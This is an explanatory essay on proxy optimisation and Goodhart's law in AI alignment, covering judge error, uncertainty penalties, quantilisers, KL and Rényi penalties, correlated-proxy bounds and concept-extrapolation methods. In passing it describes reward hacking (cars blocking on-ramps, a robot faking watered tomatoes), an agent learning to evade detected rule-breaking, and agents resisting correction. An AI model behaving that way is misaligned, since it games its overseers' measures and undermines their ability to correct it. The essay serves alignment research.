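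Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone aren't enough to detect an error that all the judges share. The score from judge $j$ is $r_j = q + e_j$, where $q$ is the response's true quality and $e_j$ is the judge's error. Adding any amount $h$ to $q$ and subtracting it from every $e_j$ leaves all the scores unchanged. If five judges each give a copied story 9 out of 10, its true quality could be 9, or it could be 2 with every judge scoring it 7 points too high.

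They also calculate how much a shared error reduces the value of adding judges. If the errors of $J$ judges have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In a test with real models, four judges were worth only about 1.5.

Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the judges with two outside measures of quality whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors. Such measures are hard to find. When they compared two candidates, both AI judges, the rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended slightly towards opposite orders. Even on maths, where a program can check the answers, their method gave no useful guarantee from 80 pairs of answers,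 and they estimate that it would need about 100,000.

The regress can also stop if an error bar is designed to grow with distance from the examples, whatever the networks have learned, as the error bar $x - 3$ does. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend looking for methods that represent such distance explicitly. But in a realistic case, someone still has to choose which differences count as distance.

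### Would a capable AI solve this by itself?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks an AI capable of science would handle these problems itself. Dearnaley considers this form of Goodhart's law a solved problem, and thinks alignment researchers still treat it as an obstacle only because so few of them are statisticians. Dearnaley's solution is to estimate the remaining uncertainty across all the hypotheses and assume the worse case accordingly. As a rule of thumb, Dearnaley suggests subtracting five standard deviations.

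Dearnaley's argument for pessimism starts from the difference between noise and ignorance. An agent can bet on noise as it would on dice, but when it doesn't know which model applies, its probabilities are partly guesses. This is often called *Knightian* uncertainty. Acting on such guesses adds random mistakes to the agent's decisions, and random mistakes usually make a well-arranged world worse. Throwing grenades at random in a city will almost certainly do harm, though in a minefield it might help by setting off mines.

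On this view, uncertainty should pull an estimate towards the result of acting at random. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, random guessing scores about 20%, which is poor but not the worst possible. Pulling an estimate towards that result is more like Smith and Winkler's correction with a low value of $m$ than like subtracting five standard deviations, which can lower an estimate without limit. This view also explains why an agent shouldn't treat errors in the two directions as equally likely when it changes something that already works well.

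Next, Dearnaley argues that science requires this skill. Scientists have to compare several hypotheses, find cheap and safe experiments that can distinguish them, and notice when a model no longer applies. An AI that kept using its models outside their valid ranges couldn't do science reliably. Dearnaley concludes that it couldn't rapidly improve itself either, and so wouldn't be the kind of AI that threatens human survival. (This leaves out AI that is dangerous only because it is good at manipulating people.)

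The last step concerns *value learners*, AIs that try to find out what people want and act on their best current understanding. A value learner with a scientist's skills would notice where its model of human preferences stops being reliable. It would avoid outcomes beyond that point, apart from careful experiments and desperate gambles. As it improved the world, it would run out of improvements it could be confident about, and so have a strong reason to study human preferences further. Dearnaley thinks this could slow the progress of advanced AI, because the AI would have to keep asking people what they think of new possibilities.

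The claim that statisticians have solved the problem is partly right, because they know what to do with an error bar of roughly the right size. But five standard deviations is enough in the worked example only if the error bar is less than five times too small. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the reward models agreed about the failures, so their disagreement would still be small if multiplied by five. Dearnaley accepts that people generally can't measure Knightian uncertainty well and sensibly takes this as a reason for more caution, but this doesn't determine how much more is needed.

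It is also less clear that doing science requires reliable error bars. A program that proposed a thousand useless drugs for every good one could still make discoveries if a laboratory tested them all. Success in research shows that the whole process catches mistakes, and experiments may catch many of them. An AI that relied on experiments to correct it might be an excellent chemist and still be badly overconfident about a plan it could try only once.

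The greater difficulty is that an AI may know the limits of a concept without caring about them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe an AI that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. A more intelligent version might understand that its developers wanted it to collect the coin, but still run right. Similarly, if an AI's goal is U itself, then U can't be wrong from the AI's point of view, so it has no error bar to subtract. Even if it could predict exactly what people would call a smile, it could go on making molecular smiley faces.

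Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that when developers catch an AI breaking rules and punish it, the AI may learn which kinds of rule-breaking they can detect, and still want to break rules when it can get away with it. Similarly, someone who buys a bad scone learns that this scone was bad, but still likes good ones. In that case, better knowledge of people's judgements would make the AI's predictions more accurate without changing its goals.

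Dearnaley's argument avoids this objection by covering only value learners, which by definition aim for V and treat U as an estimate of it. Dearnaley expects disaster from an advanced AI with a fixed goal written by people, and says the main task for alignment researchers is to build a value learner good enough to improve itself. This is a reason to build value learners, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

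Even a value learner would find mistakes about values harder to check than mistakes about physics. A thermometer doesn't share the errors of the theory it tests, but a value learner has to test its model of human preferences against people's judgements. Its training data and explanations may have influenced those judgements, which also may not give a clear answer. Dearnaley also knew of no way to build all of these abilities into a neural network with current training methods alone, and expected the AI to need explicit statistics and symbolic reasoning too.

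### New ideas and safe experiments

Byrnes argues that a penalty for unfamiliar options, if developers could make one work, might keep reinforcement learning from exploiting a reward classifier's mistakes, but would also stop the AI from coming up with new ideas. The robot in inverse reward design would similarly avoid the pot of gold.

Dearnaley replied that a fixed penalty has this drawback but a proper error bar doesn't, because the agent can shrink the error bar by learning more. If an unusual plan might be very good or very bad, the agent's priority becomes finding a safe way to investigate it. A person might run a small experiment, and an animal might explore cautiously, ready to flee. Suppose a plan has $U = 10$ and an error bar of 4. With $k = 2$ it scores 2, so the agent prefers a safe plan that scores 3. If a small trial reduces the error bar to 1 and leaves the estimate at 10,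 the score rises to 8 and the agent can go ahead.

An error bar on value also doesn't have to penalise every kind of novelty. A new drug may be a molecule that nobody has made before, but people understand its intended result, the patient's recovery, very well. The agent needs to be cautious about the drug's unknown effects, but not about whether people want the patient to recover.

The pessimistic rule won't lead the agent to run such experiments, though. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 15 or −5, the safe plan is worth 3, and a test would reveal which value is right but reduce the final payoff by 0.5. If the agent runs the test and then takes the better plan, it ends up with either 14.5 or 2.5. The average is 8.5, and the most it can lose compared with the safe plan is 0.5. But the standard deviation is 6, so with $k = 2$ testing scores −3.5, and the agent doesn't run the test.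 The rule penalises the chance of a better result than expected as much as the chance of a worse one. A strict worst-case agent doesn't run the test either, because 2.5 is less than 3.

So the agent has to value information separately from its ranking of plans. Dearnaley similarly describes two signals, one for whether to carry out a plan and another for how urgently to investigate it. Standard reinforcement learning provides a single number and has no obvious place for the second signal.

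Some questions about value are also much harder to investigate than others. Dearnaley expects it to be easier to learn which trade-offs people would accept for a cure for cancer than how AI could take over functions of government in ways they would like. A town's one-year trial of an AI administration might not show how people would feel once every government worked that way and they could no longer vote it out.

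## Staying close to known cases

Penalising uncertainty works only where the estimate of uncertainty is roughly right. Developers can instead keep the search near situations where people have already seen the concept work, so they don't need to estimate how wrong the concept is elsewhere.

### Tight boundaries

One way is to make the concept itself narrow. In Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an article for an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, Yudkowsky starts with a guessing game. Someone has a kind of number in mind, and answers "yes" to 3, 5, 13 and 19 and "no" to 4, 14 and 28. At least four concepts fit these answers:

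| Concept | Is 7 included? | Is 9? | Is −1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | no | no |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest concept, but it also accepts $9^{999}$, which is nothing like the examples. A concept that accepts only the examples is safe but useless, because it never accepts anything new. A *conservative concept* is a compromise, a fairly simple rule that accepts as few cases as possible.

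Yudkowsky applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. Developers show it five burritos as positive examples and five other things as negative examples. The simplest rule that separates them may accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, since none of the negative examples contained any. The developers could add a burrito with the toxin as a negative example, but the AI might then accept one containing ricin and, if they ruled that out too, one containing radioactive iodine. They would have to think of every poison. A tight boundary around the positive examples should exclude all of these at once, because none of those burritos contained any poison. The boundary must still include new burritos that aren't atom-for-atom copies of the first five.

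The AI has to draw the boundary in its model of what caused the camera images. A poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one, so even a tight boundary in the space of images would accept both. The model also has to include the ingredients. If it described burritos only by size, shape and temperature, the poisoned one would be right in the middle of the known examples.

Plans can be conservative too. To make a burrito, the AI would buy ingredients and cook them instead of using nanomachines. An AI that wanted smiles would produce them only on living people who felt pleasure, and only in ways that already cause smiles, such as existing drugs. Yudkowsky's example of such a drug is heroin, so this would be better than molecular smiley faces but still far from what Hibbard wanted.

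A heavy penalty for wrongly accepting things would not have the same effect, because a rule that sorts all ten training examples correctly incurs no penalty, however many poisons it would accept later. Yudkowsky also warns that a strong search may find a dangerous case inside even a narrow boundary, in which case safety depends on the definition of "conservative" having no loopholes.

In a comment on the article, Christiano (2016) objected that the idea is either not enough or not needed. Developers may hope that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intend, which Christiano thought hopeless. Or they may have a process that can judge whether something is a burrito, and only want the AI to make few mistakes about its verdicts. In that case, an AI that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can earn high rewards by making only things that fit that concept, so ordinary training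 should already produce the caution.

Yudkowsky replied that generalising cautiously from a few burritos looked much easier than building such a judge, which might have to recognise every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. The AI might also seize control of the judge, or use a poison its builders had never heard of. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the AI. If it checks 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computing on each check as the AI used to make the burrito, and the total computing goes up by only half. But he called finding a strategy that lets this judge win the biggest open problem in the approach.

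Christiano's argument is convincing where a good judge exists. Nobody has a good judge of "human flourishing", so developers have to rely on some way of generalising from known cases. For that concept, a tight boundary around the known cases seems a better choice than the simplest rule, though drawing it still means guessing which differences matter.

### Quantilisation

In a 2015 paper summarised by MIRI, Jessica Taylor proposed a restriction that needs no boundary. It starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. A *quantiliser* ranks the actions by U, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks one of those actions at random, in proportion to $\gamma$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the person, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

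Discarding everything outside the top fraction makes each remaining action $1/q$ times as likely as before. So the quantiliser takes any action $a$ with probability

$$P(a) \le \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}.$$

Let $c(a)$ be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

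A quantiliser's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the trusted distribution. Suppose a person doing some job would cause a disaster once in a million attempts. A quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ would cause it at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if U gave the disaster the highest score, in which case a maximiser would cause it every time. The bound holds for any U and needs no error bar, and Taylor showed that no other strategy with the same guarantee does better on U. Best-of-N sampling has a similar guarantee, with N in place of $1/q$, because it can choose an action only if it is one of the N draws.

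The bound doesn't help anyone choose $q$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible responses. A model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare response has the highest score and the lowest value. Quantilising this model gives:

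| $q$ | Chance of the rare response | Average V |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 51% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 4% | 50% | 0.65 |
| 2% or less | 100% | 0.40 |

The best choice here is 51%, which drops the mediocre response and keeps the good one. In the earlier example where V peaks at $x = 3$, the best choice is about 0.4%. To find either number, developers would have to know how common bad options are among the high-scoring ones, which is much the same as knowing where the domain ends. There may also be no good $q$ if every way to get a high score is harmful.

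The guarantee also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. Suppose half of the ordinary actions in some job do 1,000 units of harm and the other half do 1,000 units of good. The expected harm, not counting the good, is 500, so with $q = 1\%$ the bound is 50,000, which is useless when no action can do more than 1,000. *When to use quantilization* states the necessary assumption, which is that designers may leave some failures out of the goal but must not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

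Taylor found that quantilisers also behave poorly when they choose repeatedly. If an AI makes two choices with $q = 1/8$ each time, a harmful pair of actions can become 64 times as likely. After ten choices the factor is about a billion. The AI could instead quantilise whole sequences of actions, which matters when the harm comes from a combination of them. For example, an AI might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as a program. No single trade is unusual, but a particular sequence of a million trades could be a dangerous program.

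An old objection to agents that settle for "good enough" is that they might find that building a maximiser is the easiest way to get a good result. A quantiliser will rarely build one if people rarely do.

### Preserving the usual features of success

Armstrong has argued that people choosing $q$ have nothing to guide them, and has proposed keeping the *results* of actions normal instead. For example, an AI might have watched surgeons cut out tumours and seen a score for how few cancer cells remained. It could copy the surgeons and use a scalpel, or use a laser, which removes more of the cancer. It could also dissolve the patient in acid, which removes all of it. Both the laser and the acid are out of distribution.

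To tell them apart, the AI looks at what else was true of the high-scoring operations. The patients tended to survive, live for years, thank the surgeon and pay more taxes. They were also more likely to get dementia, because they lived longer, and to complain about pain, because patients with worse news complained about that instead. The AI then maximises the score while keeping these features about as common as before, which allows laser surgery but rules out acid.

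If the AI follows this rule strictly, it will also cause some pain, do nothing to reduce the risk of dementia and remind patients to file their tax returns. Armstrong proposes asking people which features they care about and which the AI may ignore. The AI could then reduce pain, but only until other features of a good life started to disappear, as they would if it kept everyone permanently drugged.

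This seems easier to adjust than $q$, because people can say whether they mind a patient paying less tax, but not whether 1% or 0.1% is the right fraction. It still depends on the list of features. If nobody recorded whether patients survived, dissolving them might pass.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Language-model developers usually restrict the search with a penalty on KL divergence, the measure of distance that Gao and colleagues used. It is the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new model's responses have become than under the original model. A response that goes from one in a million to 1% contributes $0.01 \times \ln 10{,}000$, or about 0.09. Training then maximises

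$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, or *reference policy*, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The effect is something like that of a soft quantiliser. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each score with its rank among the original model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The ideal result of training then makes only the top 23% of responses more likely with $\beta = 0.1$, the top 5% with $\beta = 0.01$, and the top 1% with $\beta = 0.001$. So developers have as little guidance for choosing $\beta$ as they have for choosing $q$.

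Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, much as plain selection can. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, a model can reach an average score as high as you like with a KL divergence as small as you like. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. If the model wrote responses that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred, instead of one time in a billion, its average score would rise by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead wrote responses that score above a million one time in 100,000, the average would rise by the same amount, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of more than 110.

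Nearly all of the model's responses are the same as before, so if the extreme scores come from errors, V stays about where it was. The penalty has then kept V from falling without making the model more useful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of V, loosening the penalty instead raises V without limit, provided V itself has no ceiling.

The theorem shows which models a KL penalty permits, but training may never produce them. Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring strings and found none that could be exploited in this way. If a model wrote the best string 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. They still conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Bounding the score, as ranking does, would prevent the failure, but it would be wrong for applications such as a share-trading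 agent, which must account for rare, enormous losses.

Another remedy is a penalty that grows faster. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to large increases in probability. In the example above, the order-2 divergence *rises* from 11.5 to 18.4 when the model switches to rarer, larger errors. They prove that, for many heavy-tailed distributions, limiting Rényi divergence also limits how far the average score can rise.

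To test this, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold model. They made the scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping the sign. The gold score rose and then collapsed under the KL penalty as the language model moved away from its starting point. The two scores agreed better under higher-order Rényi penalties. But limiting how far U can rise doesn't guarantee that V rises at all.

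### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) does give a guarantee about V. It calls U a correlated proxy if U has a positive correlation $r$ with V over the situations and actions that a *base policy* produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for U does worse on V than the base policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to maximise it blocked the on-ramps of a simulated motorway, which let traffic already on the motorway move freely and left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

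Their theorem covers any policy that does only things the base policy has some chance of doing. If $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ are the changes in average score and value, and $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$ are the standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, is the average of the probability ratios minus 1, whereas KL divergence is the average of their logarithms. In the example with three responses, $r$ is 0.88. Quantilising at 51% gives a $\chi^2$ of 0.96, and the theorem guarantees an average V of at least 0.83, compared with 0.74 for the original model. The true average is 0.88. At 10%, $\chi^2$ is 9 and the guarantee falls to 0.67, which is below the original model's average, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement even though one occurs.

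The theorem suggests maximising U minus $\sigma_U\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$, so a better proxy needs a weaker penalty. Unlike $q$, the penalty's strength can be estimated by comparing U with people's judgements of the base policy's behaviour. But this comparison can miss rare errors. In the earlier example where V peaks at 3, developers who checked 100 random candidates would probably find no error, estimate $r$ as 1 and set the penalty to zero.

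Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual RLHF penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the base policy, while the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Their penalty instead compares how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are the same.

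They tested these penalties on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, a chatbot with a gold reward model, and a toy robot that could water tomatoes or stand where all the tomatoes *looked* watered. The table gives the median value of V over five runs, with higher numbers better (traffic and insulin are in thousands):

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
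| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Trained on U, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on V | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. With the $\chi^2$ penalty, every policy ended up better than its base policy, and the improvement was large for insulin, where the KL penalty on actions gave none. For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties was within the variation between runs. The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because the researchers reported whichever strength gave the highest V, and developers who could measure V that well wouldn't need a proxy.

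### The price of staying close

All of these methods hold back good new actions as well as bad ones. The inequality $P(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$ applies whether $a$ is harmful or beneficial. If people would think of a certain cure one time in a trillion, a quantiliser with $q = 1\%$ will choose it at most one time in ten billion. Likewise, an agent that made medicines as conservatively as the burrito-maker makes burritos would not invent new ones. Byrnes raised the same difficulty about penalising unfamiliar options, but these methods also lack error bars that would shrink, and so ease the restriction, as the agent learns more.

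Penalties that keep a model close to known cases can also limit how much it improves. In the pandemic simulation, the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on V did. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) write that the KL penalty slows training and limits what a model can learn, and that some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Ackermann and colleagues warn that dropping it when a reward model or an AI judge gives the score risks reward hacking.

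Their own method doesn't limit how far the model moves but steers it away from sharp peaks, where a small change to the model would change its score a lot. A sharp peak often means that the model has found a quirk, such as a format that confuses the judge. This worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments, which included maths problems marked by an AI judge. They acknowledge that they haven't shown it prevents wide, flat errors, which might include a reward model overrating every list.

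People can also extend the known region by labelling cases outside it. Arbital suggests that an AI could report the unusual steps in a plan and ask about them before acting. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) starts from a judge that is right about a model's typical responses but overrates a few rare ones. In both clinical note writing and a test of sycophancy, correcting the judge with labels for responses sampled directly from the model left the reward hacking in place. Reward hacking fell when a model optimised against the judge was used to help choose which responses to label, probably because that model finds the judge's mistakes much faster than random sampling does. This method works only if the people who supply the labels can recognise the mistakes.

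### A fixed limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation overall. The paper says that training never produces a model that satisfies its objective perfectly, because the network is finite, the data are limited and training stops early, and that the objective never captures everything the developers want. Whether strong optimisation then does harm depends on the tail of the error, as in the theorems on plain selection. Nobody can measure that tail for a goal as complicated as "what people want", and the error can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. The paper therefore treats serious failure as a plausible default.

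Maier and colleagues add that a capable agent has reasons to keep running, gain resources and resist correction, whatever its goal. People might therefore be unable to reverse the failure once they noticed it. Since nobody can find the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Developers could stop training early, with a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it can't be optimised beyond a certain point.

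The argument is strongest for irreversible failures. If a chatbot gets worse, its developers can notice and go back to an earlier version, so they don't need to know the breaking point beforehand, but they would need to know it for an agent that could stop them from going back. However, the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

It is also hard to know where to set the limit. A safety margin is a distance from the breaking point, which Maier and colleagues say nobody can locate, so a limit could be far too strict or still too loose. Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting capabilities by the right amount can avoid catastrophe, but this leaves the same problem of finding that amount. It is also unclear whether a smaller model would be safer at a given level of optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the size of the language model hardly changed where the gold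 score peaked, whereas a larger reward model helped. A limit that ignored the quality of the proxy would be the same for a chatbot trained on 2,000 comparisons and a program trained on maths problems with checkable answers.

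## Extending a concept to cases its examples do not settle

A system that stays close to known cases can still run into new ones because the world changes. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a police AI that learned this definition and now arrests heart surgeons because it counts a heart stopped during a transplant as a death. A stopped heart used to go together with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, so people didn't have to decide which of these mattered until surgeons could restart hearts. The usual definition then became brain death, and it will have to change again if doctors learn to repair brains.

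### When a concept comes apart

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman use *model splintering* for cases where the features and concepts of one model of the world break down in another. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept from the first model to the second. If the concept is a goal, a reward or a preference, they call these *value splintering* and *value extrapolation*. They explain that most labels describe a bundle of features that normally occur together, so the label stops working when some of those features occur without the others.

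In AXRP's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong puts all such changes on one scale, from painting a car a new colour, which obviously leaves it a car, to changing basic physics. "Energy" had one clear successor when relativity replaced Newton's mechanics. "Temperature" has two modern successors: the physicist's definition in terms of energy and entropy, and the psychologist's account of how hot something feels. The ancient element "fire" has no real successor in physics.

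Values can splinter as well. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. This person's strong preferences stop fitting together when Yugoslavia breaks up. Armstrong distinguishes this from cases where people know what they want but haven't told the AI. The AI can ask in those cases, but the Croatian may not have an answer yet.

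Armstrong has also written a toy formalism for these changes. In it, a model of the world is a set of features plus a probability for each combination of their values. To compare an old model with a new one, you translate between their features and check whether the probabilities still match. For a gas, the old features might be pressure, volume and temperature, which are linked by the ideal gas law. The new features might be the positions and speeds of atoms. If the atoms reproduce the ideal gas law exactly, the new model only adds detail, and anything stated in the old terms still applies in the new model.

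The concepts in a new model usually don't match those in the old one exactly. According to the ideal gas law, one mole of any gas in a one-litre container at 27 °C has a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, gives about 25.2 for helium and 22.1 for carbon dioxide. The new model distinguishes situations that the old one treated as the same, and a goal stated in the old terms may not specify what to do about the differences.

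The formalism can describe almost any change of model, which limits what it can prove. Armstrong says it is easy to invent toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, and isn't sure the formalism is useful except as an aid to thinking.

One commenter objected that the theory treats two different problems as one. A classifier that has seen only black cats and white dogs will be unreliable on a white cat, even though its features haven't changed. An AI that discovers new physics, by contrast, has changed its own features. Developers might prevent the first problem by monitoring what the classifier is shown, and the second by restricting how the AI revises its model. Armstrong is more interested in what the AI should do once either problem has occurred, when the remedies may be much the same for both.

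### Keeping more than one extension

Suppose every smiling face in a set of training pictures has a red bar under it and the label "happy", while every frowning face has a blue bar and the label "sad". An ordinary network will probably learn the colour of the bar, because that is simpler. Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong and Gorman have worked on concept extrapolation, used pictures like these to test a different procedure:

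1. Train two or more classifiers that all fit the labelled pictures.
2. Give them unlabelled pictures, some with the "wrong" bar, and train them to disagree about some of these.
3. Show a person a picture they disagree about, and keep the classifier that matches the answer. If nobody is available, choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them.

Researchers call the share of mismatched pictures the *mix rate*. At a mix rate of 10%, the unlabelled pictures might look like this:

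| Picture | Share | Classifier for faces | Classifier for bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, red bar | 45% | happy | happy |
| Frown, blue bar | 45% | sad | sad |
| Smile, blue bar | 5% | happy | sad |
| Frown, red bar | 5% | sad | happy |

One answer about a smiling face with a blue bar is enough to choose between the two classifiers. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* points out that this uses a person's time better than asking for help with each strange picture, because the answer changes how the system handles all later ones.

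But one answer is enough only if the system has the right two candidates. Two more rules fit the labelled pictures, "happy if there is a smile *and* a red bar" and "happy if there is a smile *or* a red bar". If the person says that the smile with the blue bar is happy, the "or" rule survives, and it takes another question, about a frown with a red bar, to get rid of it. In general, if $n$ yes-or-no features always go together in the labelled data, the number of rules that fit is

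$$2^{\,2^n - 2},$$

because each of the other $2^n - 2$ combinations could have either label. That is 4 rules for two features, 64 for three and more than $10^{300}$ for ten.

Real pictures have far more than ten features. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows one handwritten digit above another, and the labelled pictures show either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each zero would also distinguish the two groups. Which of these features matter depends on the unlabelled pictures. If some show a zero above a one, classifying by the top digit gives a different answer from classifying by the bottom digit. If some show digits whose left and right halves don't match, the answer also depends on which half is used. The unlabelled data therefore narrow down the candidates, and a distinction that never appears in them may never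 become a candidate.

When the system has to act without an answer, Armstrong suggests combining the candidates' scores with diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. Suppose one option scores 100 under one candidate and 1 under the other, while a second option scores 20 under both. Adding the scores favours the first option, 101 to 40, but adding their natural logarithms favours the second, 6.0 to 4.6.

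Compromising between candidate extensions doesn't work when they require opposite things. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagines someone who wants a high bank balance. One extension is that they always want it high, and another is that they want it low once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. Armstrong would ignore such sudden reversals unless something in the person's behaviour hinted at them. That is sensible, but it relies on knowing which changes are relevant to people, and this is harder to judge in some cases than it is for the length of a blockchain.

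### Tests with pictures, text and a video game

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a version called DivDis. One network has several outputs, or heads, which all learn the labelled data. On the unlabelled data, training pushes the heads' answers towards statistical independence, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help to predict another's. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that always gave the opposite of another's answer would be using the same features.

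DivDis trains two heads to differ, then uses a few extra labels to choose between them. It was tested on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, in which every labelled waterbird was over water and every labelled landbird was over land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy with 16 extra labels, while an ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better network of that pair raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so most of the benefit of DivDis came from making the heads differ, and little from the extra labels.

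DivDis also did well at detecting tumours in images from a hospital that wasn't in the labelled data, with an accuracy of 90.4% compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. It was weaker on a standard set of celebrity faces, with only 55.0% accuracy on its worst group. Another method reached 81.1% on the same measure, but only when the researchers tuned it with labels for the misleading feature. Without those labels, that method's accuracy fell to 40.6%.

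Independence is the right target only at some mix rates. If half the pictures of faces are mismatched, the face classifier and the bar classifier are independent. At a mix rate of 10%, they agree on 90% of pictures, and each one's answer carries about 0.53 bits of information about the other's. DivDis would penalise this dependence, even though both classifiers label every picture correctly.

Aligned AI's benchmark measures this weakness. Its pictures have the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across the face, and a system must learn one classifier for the expression and another for the word. A system that learned only to classify the word and used that classifier for both tasks would average 75%. When the benchmark came out, Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

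A commenter said this looks like an ordinary clustering problem. Software could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, match two of them with the labelled pictures, and try both ways of labelling the other two. That seems right for this benchmark, which has four tidy groups, but it would be much harder with a concept like "human flourishing".

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires less disagreement. The developer sets a minimum mix rate. At each step, software finds the unlabelled cases where the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently about those cases only. With 1,000 pictures and a minimum of 10%, it would use 100 pictures. If the developer set the minimum at 50% when the true mix rate was 10%, it would use 500, including at least 400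 that the right classifiers agree on.

The experiments show the same sensitivity. Over six data sets, ACE with a minimum of 50% beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 50% or more but did poorly below that. On a version of the bird pictures in which some of the labelled birds had the "wrong" background, the results were:

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Bird, worst group | Background, average accuracy |
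|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9% | 53.9% | 74.0% |
| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 70.9% | 90.7% |

On the worst group, DivDis and the better version of ACE differ by no more than the variation between runs. ACE's advantage in learning the background is much clearer, so it was better at finding both concepts. The researchers propose a way to estimate the mix rate without labels, but they chose its cut-off using the test results. They also warn that classifiers that fit the labelled data may learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

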